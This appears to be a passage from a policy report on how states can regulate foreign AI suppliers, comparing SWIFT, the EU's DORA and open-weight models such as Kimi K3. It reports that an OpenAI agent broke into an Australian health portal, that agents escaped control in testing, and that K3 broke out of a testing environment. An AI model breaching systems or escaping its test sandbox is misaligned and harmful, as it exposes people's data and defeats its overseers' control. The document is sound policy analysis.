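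Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. By then his government had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its models had taken actions it did not intend. On 6 October one of its executives, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company's response was "not good enough".

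The agent came to the portal as a visitor from outside, so the breach did not depend on Services Australia being an OpenAI customer. Switching to another provider or blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not have protected the portal. The usual threat of a market state, to stop buying, is poorly suited to such a case.

### What Australia could compel

The ASD could examine the portal's servers without asking anyone's permission because the government owns them. It launched a forensic investigation, and a taskforce began an urgent review of how the government handles incidents involving AI. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the data to be moved from the dated portal to a better-protected site.

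Investigators can use the portal's logs to see which files were opened, but they need OpenAI's records to learn what instructions the agent had, how it decided to get around the restrictions and which other sites it visited. Australian officials thought it might have interacted with three more health and crime-statistics websites, though Marles said those visits appeared normal.

Australian law gave the government little power to demand prompt notice. The duty to report a data breach falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which was Services Australia, and the privacy law's notification scheme concerns personal information. In December 2025 Australia had decided to rely on existing laws rather than impose mandatory AI safeguards, so OpenAI apparently had no specific duty to report what its agent had done. In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack under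 the AI Act.

Prosecuting OpenAI would have been difficult. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, and it can cover someone abroad who breaks into a computer in Australia. But an AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI was at fault, for example because its corporate culture tolerated such conduct. The breach also happened before the Hugging Face attack, so prosecutors could not cite that attack as a warning OpenAI had ignored.

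The CLOUD Act agreement between Australia and the United States lets Australian authorities send some orders directly to American companies, but even that would have been of little use. It covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the basic Australian offence carries a maximum of two. Investigators could ask the US government for legal assistance, which is slower, or rely on OpenAI's cooperation.

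Parliament had a similar problem, because a committee can summon a witness in Australia but has no practical way to force an executive in California to appear. OpenAI had commercial reasons to cooperate, since in December 2025 it had announced plans with an Australian company for a large data centre in Sydney. The Australian government also wanted that investment, and the US government had already criticised Australia's rules for American technology companies.

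The steps that Albanese and his ministers announced in September therefore mostly repaired the government's own defences. None obliged OpenAI to change how it tested agents or to report the next breach sooner. Australia could pass a law requiring companies to report breaches by a deadline, such as 72 hours after discovery, and fine a company's Australian business for missing it. Such a law would have brought OpenAI's notice forward to August, but it would not have helped during the two months before OpenAI noticed the breach.

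### California's suit

OpenAI's headquarters, executives and many of its assets are within California's reach. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served the company with a subpoena later that month. He sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

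Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public, and that it has broken California's law on unfair competition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it ignored such an order. Changes to how it tests agents could protect Australian websites as well as American ones.

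But even California struggled to get information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but had not answered the state's detailed questions. California says in its complaint that the company responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company accuses Bonta of singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

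California also depends on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that AI-related companies there raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence did not stop Bonta from suing, though it may affect how far the state goes.

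The suit could help other governments if it makes documents about the 80 incidents public. Those governments can also ask American courts for evidence under 28 USC 1782, a federal law that lets a court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. The judge can refuse, and Australia would need a proceeding in which to use the evidence, or a real prospect of one.

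### Repeated inquiries and small markets

By early February at least nine authorities had taken up the Grok images, including those in India, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Britain, the EU, France and California. They needed many of the same facts, such as what safeguards Grok had and when the company learned that they were failing. X and xAI could answer each authority separately, and no regulator could easily check whether another had received a fuller reply.

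This duplication wastes scarce technical staff, but it has advantages. If every country had waited for Ofcom, none would have had a decision by mid-October. Different laws also covered different parts of the problem. Ofcom could examine how pictures spread on X, while the ICO looked at how xAI developed the model. Washington would probably also find it harder to retaliate against many governments at once than against one.

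Regulators could reduce the waste by sharing what they find, but the law often limits this. Ofcom may pass information to a short list of foreign regulators, which includes the European Commission and Australia's online safety regulator but not the authorities in Indonesia or Malaysia. Coordination is closer inside the EU. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, Ireland's regulator took its concerns about Grok to the Commission. This spared the member states 27 separate DSA investigations, but all of them are now waiting for the Commission to finish its own.

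A large regulator can also win court cases that a small one could not afford to fight. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for information under the Online Safety Act, and a British court dismissed their claims on 30 October. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the court let Ofcom decide what information it needs, so long as its judgement is rational, and required companies to prove any claim that a demand is too burdensome. The court did not decide how to weigh the combined burden of repeated requests. The ruling strengthens Ofcom but gives New Zealand no right to see the information Ofcom obtains.

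Small markets benefit from other countries' regulation when a company changes its product worldwide, as X did when it stopped Grok's account from undressing people in photographs. A filter that works only on British connections doesn't help them, but SpaceXAI has already built it, and extending it to another country should take little work. A small regulator could ask for the British settings, which is much easier than starting its own investigation of the model.

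Agents that break into websites are a harder problem, because each victim may know only about its own case. Australia learned of one breach in an email, while California was asking about at least 80 incidents. If the affected governments pooled their notices, they could see whether the same weakness recurred and ask OpenAI about it together. They would still need someone with the power to make the company answer. Financial supervisors often give that task to a lead authority, usually the one in the supplier's home country.

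## Joint supervision of shared suppliers in finance: SWIFT and the EU's DORA

Banks depended on a shared foreign supplier long before anyone sold frontier models. Most of them send payment instructions abroad through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that serves about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. SWIFT carries messages and holds no money, but a bank that cannot use it struggles to pay anyone in another country. Central banks around the world therefore care how well SWIFT runs, although only Belgium hosts its headquarters.

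Central banks have overseen SWIFT together since 1998. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) later set up joint supervision of the cloud companies and other technology suppliers that its banks share. In both arrangements, one authority leads and others take part. The regulators who separately asked X and xAI about the Grok images had no such arrangement.

### How central banks oversee SWIFT

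The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of SWIFT and works with the European Central Bank (ECB) and the other central banks of the G10, which has eleven member countries despite its name. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, written by the Belgian bank's head of SWIFT oversight, describes four working groups, including a technical group that examines SWIFT's systems, an oversight group that sets strategy and an executive group that takes the conclusions to SWIFT's board. According to Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions*, the executive group includes only the National Bank of Belgium, the ECB and the central banks of the United States, Britain and Japan.

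The fourth group, the Oversight Forum, dates from 2012 and adds 15 central banks, including those of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. These banks discuss the findings but do not set the strategy. Seats depend partly on a country's share of SWIFT traffic, so Kenya's central bank, for example, has none, even though Kenyan banks may find SWIFT just as hard to replace as banks in countries with seats do.

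The overseers receive board papers, security audits and incident reports, and SWIFT helps them find other internal documents. Their five expectations cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. But SWIFT describes their main instrument as "moral suasion", meaning they recommend changes and try to persuade it to make them.

Persuasion probably works better on SWIFT than on most companies because banks own SWIFT and sit on its board. Many of these banks are themselves supervised by the same central banks that oversee SWIFT, or by closely related supervisors, which gives them a reason not to help SWIFT ignore a recommendation.

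The arrangement has been less useful for questions outside financial stability. In June 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been obtaining SWIFT records since 2001 to trace terrorist funding. SWIFT kept copies of its messages at a data centre in Virginia, where American subpoenas could reach them, a standard example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. The overseers had known since 2002 but did not consider the matter part of their job, so their good access to information did nothing for the banks' customers. The National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), issued three days after the first reports, explained that the central banks were concerned with financial stability and safe infrastructure. SWIFT later rearranged its network so that messages within Europe stayed on European servers, and a 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States required Europol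 to check American requests for data.

### The Belgian law behind the persuasion

Belgium has given its central bank power to enforce some of these expectations. Van den Heuvel (2024) introduced the bill, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, and argued in it that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some financial infrastructure. The overseers also wanted legal powers to fall back on as cyber threats grew and rules for banks became stricter. Parliament adopted the bill in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

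The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) covers any Belgian provider that handles at least a billion financial messages a year, far fewer than SWIFT handles. It lets the National Bank demand any information it considers necessary, inspect a provider's premises, read its board minutes and question its staff. If SWIFT misses a deadline for fixing a problem, the bank can charge it €50,000 a day, up to a total of €2.5 million. A separate fine for breaking the law can reach 10% of the previous year's net turnover.

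The bank can also suspend SWIFT's business or replace its managers. Suspension would interrupt payments around the world, so it is hard to imagine the bank using it. Replacing the managers is a more practical threat because SWIFT could keep carrying messages. Of the governments in the earlier cases, only a frontier AI provider's home state could plausibly take similar action against it.

Most of these powers apply only after the National Bank designates SWIFT as systemic. Vincent Versluys, a risk analyst at the bank, wrote in his part of *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* that he expected this in 2026. The other central banks gain less. Belgium may sign only non-binding cooperation arrangements with them, but it must consult those that take part before it issues rules or guidance, and it may share confidential information with them. The Bank of Japan,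 for example, can influence what Belgium requires of SWIFT but cannot give SWIFT orders.

### Who decided to cut off Iranian and Russian banks

None of the central banks' working groups decided the three best-known disconnections from SWIFT.

In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving certain Iranian banks. SWIFT's owners and directors had reason to take this seriously, since large international banks need access to dollars. But SWIFT waited until European law required it to act. In March the EU banned financial messaging services for Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and within days SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. They began to reconnect in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran.

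In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement and updated a law forbidding European companies to comply with those sanctions. The US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face sanctions too. On 5 November, the day the main American measures returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and said it was in the interest of the wider financial system's stability. No European law required the suspension, and the EU, where SWIFT is based, was openly trying to preserve trade with Iran.

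After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and the EU acted together, with the EU adopting the binding measure that barred SWIFT from serving seven Russian banks from 12 March. The banks had ten days' notice, more than Anthropic's customers had in June 2026. Because Europeans were still paying for Russian energy, the EU left out Gazprombank and did not include Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June. Russia's central bank was listed as an Oversight Forum member but could not use that position to block the decision. Russia had been building its own messaging system since 2014, which helped with domestic payments, but few foreign banks had joined it.

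| Disconnection | Legal order to SWIFT | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian banks, 2012 | EU | United States, with growing European support |
| Iranian banks, 2018 | None from the EU | United States, against EU policy |
| Russian banks, 2022 | EU | EU, United States and other allies |

The 2018 case is the most worrying for countries that hope to protect themselves by hosting a supplier. Belgium had SWIFT's headquarters, the lead overseer and the EU's support, yet the United States got the suspension it wanted because SWIFT and its owners depended too heavily on American business to refuse. A home state can therefore be dependent too if another state controls something the supplier needs.

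Good supervision does not protect other financial infrastructure from such conflicts either. Filip Saffer writes in the same article as Versluys that Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, had to freeze Russian assets under Western sanctions. Russia retaliated by freezing assets of Euroclear's clients.

### How DORA selects and examines a supplier

DORA has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. Its oversight of suppliers mainly targets companies that sell computing, data and software to many financial firms. SWIFT is exempt from this oversight because DORA excludes suppliers that the EU's central banks already oversee for similar purposes.

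The process starts with the customers. Each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts and gives it to its supervisor. Three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, combine the registers and apply four criteria:

1. How badly would a large failure at the supplier disrupt financial services?
2. How important to the financial system are the firms that rely on it?
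3. How far do they depend on it for critical functions?
4. How hard would it be to replace?

A supplier that meets the criteria receives a notice and has six weeks to argue against designation. One of the three authorities then becomes its "lead overseer", generally the one that supervises the sector with the most assets among the supplier's customers. DORA differs from the SWIFT arrangement mainly in that an EU authority can lead the examination of an American company because European banks use it, whereas Belgium leads the oversight of SWIFT because SWIFT is Belgian.

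A supplier based outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical, or EU financial firms may no longer use its services. The subsidiary gives the overseer a company to deal with under European law. But the supplier may keep its data centres and engineers abroad, and the parent company remains subject to its home state's orders.

Each supplier has a joint examination team, made up of staff from the three EU authorities and the national supervisors of the banks that use the supplier. The team can demand documents, question employees and inspect premises. Outside the EU, however, it can use these powers only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. The US government could therefore stop a European inspection of a data centre in Virginia.

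After an examination, the lead overseer issues recommendations, for example on backups, security updates or the use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't.

### What happens when a supplier refuses

The lead overseer can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about the recommendations. It must first allow at least 30 days for compliance. The ceiling is 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, for at most six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover:

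€100 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €274 million a day

1% of €274 million ≈ €2.7 million a day

€2.7 million × 182 days ≈ €500 million

The daily amount is about 14 minutes of the company's turnover. Even after six months, the total would be half a percent of its annual turnover. The same company could face a fine of up to €3 billion under the AI Act.

The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation. It can publish that a supplier gave no answer or an inadequate explanation, and the banks' supervisors must then consider the risk. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to suspend its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the problem, or to end the contract. The ECB is the supervisor for the largest banks in the euro area.

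Suppose a bank in Milan uses an American company's cloud to check payments for fraud. If the supplier refuses to fix a serious weakness, the ECB could order the bank to stop using that service. The supplier would lose a customer, and perhaps many more if the ECB gave other banks the same order, but the bank would immediately lose its fraud checks unless it had another system ready. DORA therefore requires supervisors to consider whether a suspension would endanger the bank's operations.

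DORA also requires banks to prepare exit plans for services that support critical functions. Workable plans would make suspension a more credible threat, because banks could leave the supplier. In July 2024, six months before the rules applied, the National Bank of Belgium surveyed 132 financial firms. According to Noemi de Guzman, who supervises IT at the bank, some had not adequately designed or tested these plans.

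### The first critical suppliers

The three EU authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list contains 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators and telecommunications companies. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

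AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft sell AI compute and access to models, including some made by other companies. Oracle rents out large amounts of compute. IBM, also on the list, offers smaller models of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were not designated.

The omission matters less when a bank buys a model through a large cloud provider. If the bank in Milan uses Claude through AWS, the examination team can ask AWS how it keeps the service running and what it requires of its subcontractors. But Anthropic does not become a critical supplier just because AWS is one. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, the bank's supervisor can check the contract and the exit plan, but the lead overseer for AWS has no special authority over Anthropic.

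The EU authorities update the list every year, so they could add a model developer once enough banks rely on it for important work. But their information would be slightly old. The first list drew on registers that firms submitted in the spring of 2025, more than a year before Anthropic released Fable 5.

The 12-month deadline for setting up subsidiaries passed in November 2026 but required little of the large American clouds, which already had them. Outsiders may not learn much about the first examinations, because the overseer has no reason to publicly name a supplier that quietly repairs a weak backup system. A lack of public disputes could therefore mean either that the oversight is working or that the examiners have asked for little.

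### The British regime and its missing list

Britain created a parallel regime for "critical third parties" in a 2023 law. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then supervise the supplier's services to financial firms. Their rules, which took effect in January 2025, require designated suppliers to report serious incidents and test their ability to withstand disruption. The regulators can also give a supplier binding directions, whereas the recommendations of DORA's lead overseer are not binding.

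These rules applied to no suppliers for at least the first year. An AWS failure in October 2025 disrupted several British banks, and members of parliament asked why the Treasury had not designated the company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers, and urged the government to include the AI and cloud providers on which finance most depends. The EU had weaker formal powers but had already chosen 19 suppliers to examine.

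### What financial authorities said about AI

Financial authorities had already been worried about AI suppliers for some time by then. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in late 2024, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named for models and 73% of those named for cloud services.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could put the whole financial system at risk, especially if firms could not switch quickly when one failed. It also considered that, even without an outage, many banks using the same model could make the same mistake about a borrower or an asset and then all try to correct it at once. A backup supplier would help little if its model had similar weaknesses.

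In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and often lacked the data to judge how critical a particular service was. It was also concerned about the supply chain, since two banks may choose different models that run on the same company's chips or cloud.

In the spring of 2026 the concern shifted towards access, when the Bundesbank called for Mythos to be opened to Europeans. This concern conflicts with the earlier one about dependence, because a central bank that obtains a restricted model for its banks also gives them one more foreign service to depend on.

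### What would carry over to frontier AI

The register is the simplest part of DORA to copy. A health ministry could require every hospital to list the models it uses, what it uses them for, who supplies them and what would replace them. On the night of 12 June 2026, a ministry with such a register would have known which wards used Fable 5 and which of those had no alternative ready. It could have collected this information without Anthropic's cooperation or American permission.

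A joint examination team would also suit AI, where few governments have enough skilled testers. Several market states could send staff to one team, agree on its questions and share the answers. Some would have to change their laws, since regulators such as Ofcom may share what they learn only with certain foreign authorities. The European way of choosing a leader is more promising than SWIFT's, because the countries that use an AI model could appoint the lead themselves. If the lead had to come from the provider's home state, an American agency would control what the others learned, much as the White House tried to do with British testers in September 2026.

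Belgium is unusually well suited to lead the oversight of SWIFT because it is small and gains more from the other central banks' cooperation than from acting alone. The United States needs partners much less to supervise OpenAI. It also sees frontier models as a source of national power, which makes sharing their test results a larger concession.

SWIFT's ownership would be hard to reproduce by regulation. SWIFT's customers own it and elect its board, so they have good reason to keep the service reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to investors, compete to release better models and change their products much more often than SWIFT does. Persuasion can still work, as when Anthropic fixed flaws that American government testers had found. But a hospital that uses these companies' models has no board seat through which to demand such fixes.

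DORA avoids this problem by acting through the suppliers' customers. A bank needs a licence, so its supervisor can tell it which contract terms to demand and, in the end, which supplier to drop. Governments could use the same method in other regulated sectors, such as health and energy. It would do less to protect people who use a chatbot at home, and nothing to protect someone harmed by a model they never bought, as in the Medicare breach.

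The examiners would also need different skills. Financial overseers mostly check whether a supplier is secure and can keep its service running. A frontier model can pass both checks and still help an attacker, or begin giving worse medical summaries after an update. An AI team would need to test each important version, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, and would need the right to be told when the version changes.

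Neither design would have kept Fable 5 available in Europe. Even if Anthropic had been a critical supplier with a subsidiary in Dublin, the Commerce Department's order would still have bound the company in California, and a European penalty could not have given it an export licence. The exit plan would have been more useful. A bank or hospital could have switched to a second model on Friday night if it had already tested that model on its own records. With only a written plan, it would have had to spend the weekend testing whether the plan worked.

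## Open-weight models as a substitute: Kimi K3

If a hospital's backup model for the next Friday-night shutdown comes from another American company, the Commerce Department could switch that one off too. An open-weight model avoids this problem because once the hospital has copied the published weights onto its own machines, neither the developer nor any government can withdraw them remotely.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. It came close to the best American models on many tasks, so it is a good test of whether published weights can free a country from foreign providers.

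### What Moonshot released

Moonshot released K3 as an online service on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Simon Willison (2026), so it fits on an ordinary disk drive and takes a few hours to copy over a fast connection.

Moonshot AI's licence is free, has no expiry date, and allows anyone to use, copy, modify and sell the model. The main restriction applies to companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Internal use is exempt.

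The hospital in Lyon could therefore run K3 for its own staff without anyone's permission. A French cloud company running it for every hospital in the country would probably need Moonshot's consent, because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed the threshold, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. The consent requirement matters most to countries where few hospitals have the staff to run a model themselves. The terms may also get stricter, since the licence for K2, a year earlier, only required large businesses to display the model's name, as Willison notes.

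With its own copy, the hospital can choose when to change versions, test the model without Moonshot knowing, and train it further on French medical notes. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese developers usually keep their training data and training code private, so the hospital cannot find out everything about how Moonshot made K3. Moonshot also provides K3 without a warranty, so the hospital would have little recourse if a summary left out a patient's allergy.

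### How close K3 comes to the frontier

K3 is nearly as good as Fable 5 at ordinary office work. On GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work in pairs, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* cites ratings of 1,686 for K3 and 1,747 for Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 59% of the time. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on a test of reasoning over long documents (74.7 against 70.0) but lower on a set of very hard academic questions (43.5 against 53.3). Moonshot chose which results to present, although some come from independent testers.

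The gap is much wider for cyberattacks. AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published their joint test results for K3 on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

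AISI and CAISI also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help with an attack from those models than the scores suggest. K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route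 through it that was built in deliberately.

K3 would therefore be a good replacement for Fable 5 on a hospital ward, but a poor one for Mythos 5 at a national cyber agency. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need a frontier model. An agency could use K3 for those tasks while it tried to regain access to a better model.

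Researchers also measure the gap by how many months ago the best closed model was about as good as today's best open one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap was about three months on average, based on an index that combines many tests. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks shrank in 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). At the end of March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that no public model had completed a similar simulated attack on a company. Less than four months later, K3 completed one, though it could not do so reliably.

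The lag looks shorter when open models are compared with models that anyone can buy than with restricted models such as Mythos 5. Tighter limits on access to American models could also make the lag grow again if Chinese developers of open models rely on distilling them, as Anthropic alleges.

### The chips that K3 needs

Moonshot stores K3's weights at about 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number of chips would be:

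2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9, so 10 chips

The actual files are larger, partly because this number format adds a scaling factor to each small block of weights. They total 1,560 gigabytes and need 12 H200 chips, which leaves little memory for the text the model is working on. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a hospital would buy two servers. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, can hold the whole model with about 700 gigabytes to spare. Moonshot's page in Dell's catalogue lists such a server as compatible.

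K3 needs all this memory even though it uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, to process each token (a word or part of a word). It uses a different set for each token, so all the parameters have to be loaded in memory.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a linked group of at least 64 chips, which can serve many people at once more efficiently than a smaller group. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. At the same cost and power per chip, 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million and draw about 100 kilowatts. Most governments could afford several such systems, though they would also need engineers to run them.

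Most countries would have to import the chips, and some need American permission to do so. Chips already installed would keep working if supplies stopped, so a government that expects a cutoff can buy early.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copy of the weights and regularly practise switching to it. Hugging Face, the platform where most people download K3, is an American company, and the US government could order it to remove the files. Keeping a copy costs almost nothing, so even a country without suitable chips yet could make one now.

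### China's draft limits on exporting weights

Chinese developers supply nearly all current open-weight models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. In July 2026 the Chinese government seemed eager to share them. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi Jinping encouraged open source without conditions, and that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

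On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains:

- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
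- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

K3 passes the second test. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model is thought to pass the first test, because the largest used about a fifth of the required compute.

The draft would not affect existing copies of K3, because it exempts technology that is already public. A developer that wanted to publish a new model of this size might qualify for "automatic authorization". That should be easy to get at first, but the process would allow the ministry to refuse later.

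Under the draft rules, foreign customers could use a restricted Chinese model through an app or website without an export licence, but running it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export and require one. The licence requirement would therefore apply only to the kind of access that China could not later cut off. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and is not targeting any country, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

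The consultation closed on 15 November, and the rules were still unsettled when Akin described them five days later. One part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be a way to record open releases.

Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft may not explain Alibaba's decision, because the company had already kept a top model closed earlier in 2026, apparently for business reasons. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is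 making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, though she thinks it is not doing so now.

A stop would affect countries that have built national models on Chinese ones. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen. People who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, found that it uses DeepSeek V3. Both models would keep working, but their developers would eventually need a different base for new versions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes similar uncertainty for Indian businesses.

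### American pressure on users of Chinese models

The United States could deter the use of K3 without interfering with existing copies. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models prompted lobbying on both sides. A group writing for 179 founders and companies asked the government to preserve access. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing closed models, argued the opposite to officials the same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

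In mid-October The Straits Times still described American sanctions as a possibility, and the United States appears to have had no general ban on using Chinese weights by late November. Several federal agencies and states had barred DeepSeek from official devices in 2025, but in a June 2026 memorandum the president told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers.

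If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, the copy in Lyon would keep running. But the companies that maintain the hospital's software might stop supporting K3 to protect their American business, much as SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 without a European order. Washington could also require countries to give up Chinese models in return for chips. The United Arab Emirates has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China as part of such a deal. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the same government could then control both a dependent country's American models and its fallback.

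The July letter for the 179 founders and companies sensibly proposed that the government could set strict requirements for models that a company in China operates remotely, while leaving people free to run downloaded weights domestically unless the Chinese developer keeps control or can see their data. Such a rule would protect the hospital's copy, but Washington had not committed to one.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

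AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards would have helped only for a while, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Anthropic can suspend an attacker's account, as it could with the group it caught in 2025, but Moonshot cannot cut off someone who runs K3 privately. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

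A government that encourages hospitals to adopt open-weight models therefore has to help those hospitals defend against attackers who use the same models. Removing dangerous abilities before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, probably protects the public better than teaching a model to refuse, but it makes the model less useful to the cyber agencies that need a replacement for Mythos 5.

The hospital would also have to supply its own safeguards. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of an AISI testing environment. The hospital should limit which systems K3 can reach and give it no more access to patients' records than each task requires.

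### The encryption precedent

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could generally export only weakened versions. The international edition of the Netscape browser used 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one using about 120 workstations. Strong encryption was already available abroad. Philip Zimmermann's program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991, and MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which people could export and scan. American companies complained about lost sales, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

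Like PGP, K3 exists in too many copies for any government to recall. But PGP ran on a home computer, and K3 needs expensive chips whose export the United States already controls. Many users will therefore reach even open-weight models through cloud companies, which governments can regulate much more easily than millions of home computers.

Models also become outdated faster than ciphers. A good cipher can stay secure for decades, and a few mathematicians can design another. K3 was already behind the frontier when it came out, and training its successor takes far more compute than most countries have. A government cannot recall published weights, but it can still prevent future releases by giving orders to a handful of companies.

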